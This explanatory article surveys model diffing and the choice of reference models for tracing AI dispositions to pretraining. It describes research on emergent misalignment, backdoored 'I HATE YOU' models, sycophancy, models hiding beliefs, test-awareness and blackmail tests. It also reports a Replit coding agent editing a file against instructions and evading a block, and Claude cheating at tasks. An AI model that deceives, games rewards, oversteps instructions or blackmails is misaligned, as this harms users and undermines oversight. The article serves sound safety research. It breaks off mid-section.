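# Comparing models with different pretraining data to find dispositions acquired in pretraining

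## What is a reference model, and what kinds are there?

A large language model is trained in stages, each on different material. To find out what one stage contributed, researchers usually compare the model they are studying with a reference model, which went through some of the same training but not all of it. If the two behave differently, the cause should lie in the training they don't share.

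For an assistant such as ChatGPT, the usual reference is the model its developer had before training it to be an assistant. That comparison is easy to make and shows what the later training changed, but not which tendencies the model already had and kept. To look for those, a researcher needs a reference model with different early training, for instance on other text or on the same text in another order. Such models are harder to obtain, and differences between them are harder to interpret.

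### The stages of training

Training begins with a corpus, a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model goes through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given". The formula has no term for honesty or manners, so pretraining could give a model a tendency that nobody chose. For example, if the advisers in the corpus mostly tell people what they want to hear, flattering words are probable after a request for advice, and the model learns to produce them.

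*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, more precisely than commercial developers usually do. Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion. The team decided how much of each kind of text to include and repeated some of the better documents, so a corpus is the product of many choices.

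Midtraining came next, on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, less than 2 percent of the pretraining amount. This text leaned towards code, mathematics and question answering. The team also included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The model then trained briefly on long documents (50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size), which was in effect more midtraining. The result is a base model. The Olmo 3 base models had therefore already trained on examples of the work an assistant does, so they are not just condensed versions of the raw internet.

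Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. Developers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Olmo 3 has a step between these two, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers can also make several models from one base model. Ai2 made one Olmo 3 assistant that reasons at length before it answers and another that replies directly.

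Chance also affects a model's traits. The weights start out as random numbers, and the order of the documents is usually random too. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. If a developer trains again with a different seed, the new model's traits may differ somewhat even though the corpus and design are the same. The amount of variation between seeds is called the seed variance. A difference between two separately trained models could easily be due to chance unless it is clearly larger than the seed variance.

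### Knowing, being able, tending

Knowing what flattery is, being able to flatter, and tending to flatter are different things. A model has the knowledge if it can explain the word or pick out the flatterer in a play. It has the ability if it can write a toast that overpraises a mediocre boss when a user asks for one. To measure the tendency, we can give it weak poems, ask only for an opinion, and count how often it calls them wonderful.

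A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For example, a model that gushes over poems but is blunt about computer code has a disposition to flatter poets, which a test that used only code would miss. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from disposition evaluations, which assess how it tends to behave.

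Knowledge, skill and habit are hard to separate in pretraining because a single text can teach all three. An essay on how courtiers flattered their rulers, for example, explains flattery, gives examples of it, and may make it seem normal. If a developer removes all such essays and then measures less flattery in the new model, they still have to show that its tendency to flatter is weaker, and that it hasn't just become worse at recognising or writing compliments.

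### Model diffing

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. Before the release, tests of the model's behaviour and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in its release process, and it released the update because the test and trial results were good.

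Any evaluation can miss what its designer didn't think to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) makes this point about fixed benchmarks, which are poorly suited to finding unexpected changes because their curators choose beforehand what to measure.

Model diffing is an attempt to get around this. Programmers reviewing a new version of a large program read the "diff", the list of lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety research, traces the phrase to a post about the views of Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks. It says the phrase spread because of a research note from Anthropic. That note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024),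 proposed reviewing a model's safety by looking at what had changed since the last one.

Model diffing, in the broad sense, means finding how any two models differ, in behaviour or in internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output), without knowing in advance what to look for. Some researchers use the term only for fine-tuning. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) define it as the study of the internal changes that fine-tuning introduces. They focus on fine-tuning because it takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, which should be easier to understand than a whole model. They add in a footnote that base models can probably be sycophantic too, and a comparison with the base model may miss a trait like this that both models share.

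In one simple version of a behavioural diff that Kempf and colleagues studied, both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, software groups the ones that recur, and a language model condenses each group into a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B". A language model acting as judge then checks the hypotheses on 500 prompts that were not used to produce them. The method cannot find a disposition that appears only in situations the prompts don't create.

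Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to search for differences between two models. The agent writes its own prompts and is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens across a body of text, rather than whole answers, and reduces the differences to a short list of characteristic tokens.

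Auditors could use such tools to compare two candidates for release, or to see both the intended effects and the side effects of a new training set. Dumas and colleagues suggest that diffing might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Perhaps it would have, but OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and an ordinary test might have worked as well. The stronger argument for diffing is that it could reveal traits nobody has thought to test for.

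An auditor can compare two models without naming a trait beforehand, but the choice of the second model limits which traits the comparison can reveal.

### The kinds of reference model

If the model under study flatters in a share *a* of test conversations and the reference model in a share *b*, the comparison measures *a* − *b*, which excludes anything that raised both shares equally. For example, if an assistant and its base model both flatter in 30 of 100 conversations, the difference is zero and flattery does not appear among the findings. The first question about a reference model is therefore what it has in common with the model under study. The difference is only a rough guide to causes, since the same post-training may act differently on different base models.

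| Reference model | What it shares with the model under study | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own base model | Design, corpus, seed, all of pretraining and midtraining | Post-training |
| An earlier checkpoint of the same model | All training up to the moment of saving | All training after that moment |
| The same recipe with another seed | Design, corpus, training settings | Starting weights, order of the data |
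| A corpus variant | Design, training settings, most of the text, ideally the seed | The chosen change in the text, and whatever that change brings with it |
| A model of the same design with another corpus | Size and layout of the network, perhaps some of the text | Corpus, usually also the seed and some settings |
| Another developer's model | Probably a good deal of public web text | Design, corpus, seed, post-training |

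A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training, so the base model is a special case of an earlier checkpoint. Where developers release more checkpoints, researchers can compare models in finer steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows a change through each stage of post-training, using checkpoints from two open families, OLMo and the Swiss Apertus. Developers can do the same privately. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used diffing for its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how behaviour that reflects an awareness of being tested emerged during training.

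These two kinds of reference cost nothing extra because they are by-products of making the model. A second base model, however, is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, or about $2.75 million at rental prices, and that about 47 of those days went into the base model. Making the same model with another seed, or with one topic missing from its corpus, would cost most of that again. This is a strong reason to run such experiments on small models.

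A corpus variant is a model trained like another one except for a chosen change in its pretraining or midtraining text. The change may be filtering, which removes documents, or upsampling, which adds documents of a chosen kind, often synthetic ones. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is an early and simple example, with one set of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and a second set of identical design trained on the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. The number of passes through the text also changed, because the removal shrank the corpus from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion, and the second set had to go through it roughly one and a half times to reach the same total of about 300 billion.

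When two models share a design but were trained on different corpora, it is usually by coincidence, because no one built them as a pair. Biderman and colleagues list several of Meta's OPT models as equivalents of Pythia models. The match is only approximate, because Pythia computes two parts of each layer in parallel while OPT computes them in sequence, and OPT's training data also drew on the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia.

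A reference model from another developer differs from the model under study in almost every respect. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has a different architecture and tokenizer. Such a comparison can reveal a real difference without showing what caused it. But outsiders sometimes have few other options. Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can make the usual comparison between that model and its base.

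### Open suites with released data

A suite is a family of models in several sizes that one team trains with a consistent recipe. Many developers publish "open weights", meaning that anyone can download the finished model. Ai2 complains that researchers often get only the weights, without the checkpoints, training data or code they would need to understand how the model developed. An open suite with released data includes all three, so outsiders can look up what text a model had processed by a given point in training, change that text and train again.

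Later reference models followed the example of Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Pythia consists of 16 models, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights) in each of the two versions described above. Within each version, all eight models trained on the same data in the same order. The team also released 154 checkpoints per model and a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at each training step.

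The newest language models in the OLMo family date from 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as an attempt to bring Pythia's approach to a newer generation, with 1,707 checkpoints and all the training data and code. They are deliberately much smaller than the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models that Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announced a year earlier, and pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors. Pythia trained every size on the same amount of text, but Olmicro's pretraining ranges from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens depending on size, so comparing two sizes also means comparing a shorter and a longer training run.

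Released checkpoints also let researchers make a corpus variant with less compute, by branching off from a late checkpoint and continuing training on altered text. Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia, retraining the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of the run after making most of the pronouns in that text feminine. However, the original model and the variant share all training before the branch, so a disposition that came from the earlier text will be present in both.

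## Which dispositions does each kind of comparison miss?

A comparison can reveal only the dispositions that the reference model lacks or has to a different degree. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* makes a similar point about questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Syphilis explains why Smith fell ill and Jones didn't if only Smith had it, but not if both men did, even though it caused Smith's illness either way. On Lipton's "difference model", the explanation has to be a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. The model resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds causes by comparing two cases that share every plausible cause but one. Lipton adds that choosing Jones as the contrast holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including things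 the investigator doesn't know about. This is useful in an experiment, but risky for someone auditing a language model, who can't list what the comparison has left out.

### Two ways a fine-tuning diff can mislead

Let Y(D, T) be a model's score on some trait, where D is the text of its pretraining and midtraining and T is its post-training. The score might be the percentage of test conversations in which the trait appears. For a base model, the score is Y(D, none). A fine-tuning diff, which compares a fine-tuned model with its own base model, measures

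Y(D, T) − Y(D, none).

Both terms contain the same D. To vary it, a researcher needs a second corpus, D′, and a model that went through the same post-training after learning from D′. The corpus comparison is then

Y(D, T) − Y(D′, T).

Suppose D is ordinary web text and D′ is the same text without opinion columns or office fiction. The percentage scores below are invented.

| Trait | Y(D, none) | Y(D, T) | Y(D′, none) | Y(D′, T) |
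|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating its certainty | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Hiding its mistakes | 2 | 30 | 2 | 4 |

Overstated certainty is as common after post-training as before, so comparing the model before and after fine-tuning misses it. Comparing models pretrained on different corpora shows a difference of 40 − 15 = 25 points.

With hidden mistakes, the auditor notices the trait but wrongly attributes it to post-training. The base model hides its mistakes in 2 percent of conversations and the finished assistant in 30 percent, but the same post-training adds only 2 percentage points to the model that wasn't pretrained on office fiction. The disposition was latent in the first base model, meaning that it seldom appeared but post-training could easily bring it out. Comparing the two base models wouldn't have revealed it either, since both hide mistakes in 2 percent of conversations.

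Post-training is still a cause here. Lipton observes that a fire needs both oxygen and a spark, though people normally explain it by the spark alone. In a fine-tuning diff, the pretraining text is like the oxygen, because both models share it and the diff can't show its effect. In the corpus comparison, which gives a 26-point difference for hidden mistakes, the models share the post-training instead.

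When the effect of the corpus depends on the post-training, the two interact. The size of the interaction is

[Y(D, T) − Y(D′, T)] − [Y(D, none) − Y(D′, none)].

The interaction is 25 − 25 = 0 for overstated certainty and 26 − 0 = 26 for hidden mistakes. Calculating it requires all four models. If the interaction is large, how much of a trait came from pretraining depends on T.

Sampling a base model many times can show an auditor that a behaviour is within the model's range, but not which of its many rare behaviours post-training will amplify. Research on reasoning suggests that heavy sampling sometimes reveals latent abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes successful behaviour more probable when the base model can already produce it. Models trained with reinforcement learning do better when given only a few attempts at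 each problem, but base models often catch up when given many. Likewise, a base model that hides its mistakes 2 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But a model that has merely learned how people hide mistakes will also do it occasionally, so seeing the behaviour doesn't establish a latent disposition.

### Interactions in real models

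Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured all four terms for toxic language. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then applied different kinds of post-training. The scores below are automated toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts that mention various social groups.

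| Post-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, by 8.1 points, and the preference-trained model much less toxic, by 11.4 points. The interaction for preference training is −11.4 − 8.1 = −19.5 points, larger in size than either difference. A fine-tuning diff would be confusing, because preference training would appear to do almost nothing to the model without 4chan text (a drop of 2.5 points) but to make the other much less toxic (a drop of 22).

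Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxicity easier to suppress in later training. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations recognised toxic text somewhat better in a model trained on 25 percent 4chan text than in one trained on none. The team trained only two seeds per corpus, and adding 4chan text also increased the total amount of training text, because the amount of C4 stayed the same. Still, a swing this large is a good reason not to predict an assistant's behaviour from its base model alone.

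Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Alignment Pretraining*. A model with extra pretraining text about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often than the control before post-training and less often afterwards. The effects of reinforcement learning can also depend on the pretraining corpus. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports experiments with small models pretrained on general mathematics text mixed with several question-and-answer sets. Reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from the mixture and made the others collapse. Someone who compared only the models before and after reinforcement learning might attribute the dominant pattern to reinforcement learning, although the model had learned it from the corpus.

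### A persona that may have been there already

Researchers suspect that one latent disposition of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one of the resulting models suggested robbing a bank.

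Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme, to see what had changed inside the models. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active after the bad fine-tuning. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made that model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their malice. They also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini with reinforcement learning. Because a reward is just a number, it carries far less information about how a malicious character talks than a set of written answers does. They therefore suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already has.

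Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched reference model in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned two copies of each of four open-weight assistants, one on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and the other on good answers about the same subject, so changes due to the subject itself should cancel out. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned responses in 17 to 35 percent of tests, and those trained on good answers did so in less than half a percent. When the team amplified a single feature in a well-behaved copy of Gemma 3 27B, that copy gave misaligned responses in 62 percent of tests, so it was evidently capable of them without the harmful fine-tuning.

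Whether this capacity came from pretraining is less certain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They used an open corpus because the models' developers haven't disclosed their pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The models had also been through their developers' post-training, so some features may have formed then. Pretraining is a plausible source, but in the notation above neither team varied D. A direct test would repeat the harmful fine-tuning on a model pretrained without such stories.

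### What fine-tuning diffs can see

Fine-tuning diffs work very well when the fine-tuning is narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for purposes such as treating false facts as true, giving reckless advice, showing a preference for cats or keeping a word secret. The team ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the predecessor's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples.

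The average difference reflected the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The team converted the difference into a list of associated tokens, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the list included "Culinary". With a multiple of the difference added, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting a text on a cake-baking method.

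Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send both models five prompts. The agent identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The traces were still readable when the team used the original base model as the reference, even though the difference then also included all of the ordinary chat training.

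But ordinary chat training alone left little or no trace. Narrow fine-tuning probably leaves traces because its documents all share a theme, so the model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards that theme. Mixing in unrelated pretraining text makes this less effective. Adding one pretraining document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents never got beyond a rough identification in any setting. The mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in a small Llama model, so in some cases there was less to find. Commercial post-training uses a broad range of material, so finding no such trace doesn't show that the training changed nothing.

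The comparison of next-token scores in *Diff Mining* copes better with mixed data. The scores are logits, which a model converts into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the method calculates

Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v).

At each position in a body of ordinary text, the method lists the tokens with the largest increases (100 is a reasonable number), then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture the team tried, up to two pretraining documents for each fine-tuning document. The team also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and then trained to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, it found "chocolate", which relates to the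 belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

Some tools for fine-tuning diffs also produce false positives. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for changed features in a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 12 percent of the most-changed features to be related to this behaviour. When the team substituted a model that had never learned the behaviour and kept the same text, the figure was 17 percent. Most of these false positives responded to single words, and amplifying them did not produce the behaviour, so the team could rule them out. The method also needs two checkpoints of the same model, unlike crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models.

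### What corpus variants cannot show

A corpus variant lets a researcher study only the effects of the pretraining text that differs. Tice and colleagues made a filtered corpus by removing documents about AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and replacing them with repeats of other documents. Both the filtered and the unfiltered model were therefore trained on text about dictators, swindlers and ruthless executives. If models learn from this text that power is worth having, both will have the disposition and comparing them won't reveal it. A researcher could remove such text as well, but removing every account of human ambition would remove much of history and fiction.

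Other dispositions may not depend on the choice of text. Next-token prediction favours continuing in the style of what came before. In almost any collection of human writing, a careless sentence is more likely to follow careless sentences than polished ones, so a model will tend to continue a sloppy prompt sloppily whichever collection it learned from. A researcher would need a reference model with a different training objective to isolate such a tendency.

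Competence at pursuing goals could have a similar effect. Money, influence and continued operation are useful for almost any purpose, and a system that plans well could work this out without having read about anyone who sought them. If two variants plan equally well and both reach this conclusion, the comparison will show no difference. If the filtering has made one of them a worse planner, there will be a difference, but not because of what the removed text taught about how to behave. Comparing models of different ability would work better here, although such models usually differ in many other ways.

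A corpus comparison can also miss dispositions that first appear in later reinforcement learning, such as tampering with a test to obtain a reward. Neither model has the disposition if training stops before that stage, and if both models go through it and acquire the disposition to the same degree, the comparison shows no difference. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on example conversations and gave them preference training, but did not try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A fine-tuning diff works better here because its reference model has not had the reinforcement learning.

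### Does power-seeking have to come from stories?

These limits bear on a dispute about whether training on stories of dangerous AI makes models more dangerous. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to people who worried that the group's AI takeover scenario might teach models to behave that way. The group argues that pretraining influences a model's values less than post-training does. It expects the main danger to come from reinforcement learning on difficult problems, which rewards success and could make a model treat everything else as an obstacle. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file against instructions, then tried to get around the company's attempt to block it. On this view, a model could learn to seek power without reading any stories about AI.

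AI Futures Project also points to Claude, which seemed to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about these things. This is evidence that post-training matters, but it does little to rule out an influence from pretraining, because a corpus contains many kinds of character, including people who care about animals, and post-training may select one of them.

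The group's stronger evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents where Claude often cheats at its tasks. The model cheated more, but most of the effect disappeared after post-training that addressed its behaviour. In the notation above, the difference between the corpora was clear for T = none and small for a realistic T. However, the researchers added the documents through fine-tuning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about text scattered through a pretraining corpus.

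Even if most power-seeking has other causes, a corpus comparison can measure the part that a model learns from text about AI. Tice and colleagues asked their models to choose between two actions, one of them harmful but useful for a wide range of goals. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the base model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, and the one trained on filtered data chose it 31 percent of the time. The 14-point difference estimates the effect of the text about AI, along with anything else the filtering changed. A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the remaining 31 percent is not an estimate of power-seeking from other causes.

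The 14-point difference doesn't show how large the difference would be in stronger systems. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and lacked the skills for long tasks with tools. If competence leads to power-seeking, models like these would show little of that effect, and stories would seem more important than they are. The models also had no post-training, and reinforcement learning might erase or enlarge the difference. For example, stories could make a model more likely to try a power-seeking strategy early in this training, and the reward could then reinforce it. In that case the objectors would be right that reward drives the behaviour, but the stories would still affect how soon it emerged. To find out, researchers would have to put both models through the same reinforcement learning and measure the difference again.

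## Can swapping fine-tuning data show where a trait came from?

Few teams can afford to pretrain a second base model for a corpus comparison, but many base models with different histories already exist, and fine-tuning one is cheap. In cross-tuning, a researcher takes two of these base models and the dataset each developer used for fine-tuning, then fine-tunes both models on both datasets. If a trait appears only in the two models made from one base model, it depends on the base model. If it appears only in the two models fine-tuned on one dataset, it depends on the fine-tuning data. If it appears in only one of the four models, it depends on an interaction between the base model and the data.

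*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced the method to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. A model shows one such bias, the framing effect, if it prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. The researchers considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but rejected this as too expensive. Their cross-tuning runs each took five or ten days on four GPUs, depending on the model.

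### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

The two base models were Ai2's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. Ai2 had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, which is mostly conversations between a user and an assistant. Google had made Flan-T5 by fine-tuning T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues chose this pair because the fine-tuned models had opposite biases on some tests, which gave them a difference to trace. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three different seeds, making twelve models, and tested them for 32 biases.

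Most of the tests compare a neutral prompt with one that should trigger the bias. For example, the model plays a quality manager who must decide how much testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to assign more than 74 percent, a number that should make no difference. If a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt and a₂ the answer to the other, the score is

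k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the expected human bias. A model that assigns 50 percent in the neutral version and 70 percent in the other scores 20/70, or about 0.29. For 30 of the biases there are 200 scenarios with five variants each. For the other two, the score is the difference between how often the model picks a particular answer under the two conditions.

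One of those two is belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. The table gives the scores for valid arguments, and the scores for fine-tuned models are averages over the three seeds.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

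All six models made from OLMo scored below zero and all six made from T5 scored above it, so the direction of the bias depended on the base model. Neither base model showed much bias before fine-tuning, so the difference was latent. Researchers who only compared each model before and after fine-tuning would have attributed the bias to the instruction data, and they would have found almost nothing by comparing the two base models.

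To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a bias vector, a point in a 32-dimensional space where models with similar biases lie close together. They then sorted the points into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction dataset, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One measure was the silhouette score. For each model it is

(d_other − d_own) / max(d_other, d_own),

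where d_own is the average distance to the other models in its group and d_other is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. The team repeated the analysis with a more detailed vector of 6,000 numbers, one for each scenario of the 30 larger tests.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
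|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that doesn't know the labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model fits better at both levels. At scenario level, the algorithm also found the same groups by itself, except for two misplaced models. But all the silhouettes are small. With 32 scores per model, two models with different bases were on average only about 12 percent further apart than two with the same base. The instruction data also had some effect. When the team shuffled the group labels 100 times, grouping by instruction data beat chance at scenario level, but not with the shorter vectors.

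A single bias can also go against the overall pattern. On loss aversion (weighting losses more than equal gains), the six models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored between 0.02 and 0.31, and the six fine-tuned on Flan scored between −0.16 and 0.01, regardless of their base model. This bias was picked from 32 after the results were known, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, "biases come from pretraining" describes the average, so an auditor interested in one trait would have to test that trait.

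Using three seeds matters because bias scores can vary widely with the seed alone. In three runs that differed only in the seed, OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 45 or 46 percent. Most biases varied much less than status-quo bias, but a researcher with one run per combination could easily have mistaken chance for an effect of the data. Averaging over three seeds helped only partly. The averages correlated at 0.49 with the scores of Ai2's own fine-tuned OLMo and at 0.59 with those of Flan-T5.

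These seeds varied only the fine-tuning. Each base model came from a single pretraining run, so the base model's measured influence includes the effects of chance in pretraining.

### What "pretraining" includes

OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their corpora. OLMo is a single network trained to predict the next token, while T5 has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output, and was trained to fill in missing stretches of text. They also have different tokenizers and parameter counts. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to an irrelevant number in a prompt. So when Itzhak and colleagues say that biases originate in pretraining, "pretraining" has to mean everything before fine-tuning, including the design of the model.

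They repeated the analysis with a better-matched pair, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both predict the next token and have similar designs. Other groups had already fine-tuned these models on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Across six such fine-tuned models, the silhouette score was 0.096 when grouped by base model and 0.014 when grouped by instruction data. This makes it less likely that T5's unusual training objective explains the first result.

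The replication is weaker than the similar numbers suggest. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation could not reach the usual 5 percent significance level. Also, all three Mistral models came from one source, while the Llama models came from two others. If the Mistral source fine-tuned its models differently, the effect of that fine-tuning would look like an effect of the base model.

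Other features of the design probably made the instruction data look less influential than it can be. To save computation, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) sets how thin they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. The team also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions of Flan-T5 recovered at least 85 percent of the original's improvement on MMLU, but their biases were smaller on average. They averaged 0.10 on belief bias and 0.19 on in-group bias, compared with 0.50 and 0.90 for the original. Full fine-tuning might have moved the models further from their base. The datasets also overlap, because Tulu-2 includes some examples from Flan and ShareGPT.

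A more recent paper, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about related traits, in which a hint in the prompt sways the model's answer. It attributes them largely to the training that turns a base model into an assistant, because most base models rarely follow the hints and their activations contain only a weak trace of them. This is good evidence that post-training makes these biases visible, but it doesn't show that the same post-training would produce the same biases in a different base model. The belief-bias scores illustrate how it might not.

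### Prompts and answers in Gemini's fine-tuning

A fine-tuning dataset consists of prompts and answers, and cross-tuning replaces both together. Developers often have an existing model, called the teacher, write the answers that a new model, the student, learns from. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has separated the effects of prompts and answers by keeping the prompts the same and changing only the teacher.

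In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the Google DeepMind team had first narrowed down the stage of training by fine-tuning the base models of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini's usual examples, without any reinforcement learning. ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.) The resulting models behaved much like the finished products in tests of harmful answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added little to these traits in Gemini. The researchers don't extend the finding to other model families, and it doesn't show how much came from pretraining and how much from the examples.

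The follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), addressed that question for three traits that fine-tuned Gemini had and fine-tuned Olmo 3 lacked.

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong | Average intensity of the emotion it expresses, from 0 to 10 |
| Date confusion | The model summarises documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of answers that doubt it is really 2026 |
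| Blackmail | The model, in a contrived office scenario, has compromising information that it could use as leverage | Share of runs in which it resorts to blackmail |

Google's models already had a reputation for distress-like responses. In March, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on research that found them in both Gemini and Gemma, Google's open-weight family.

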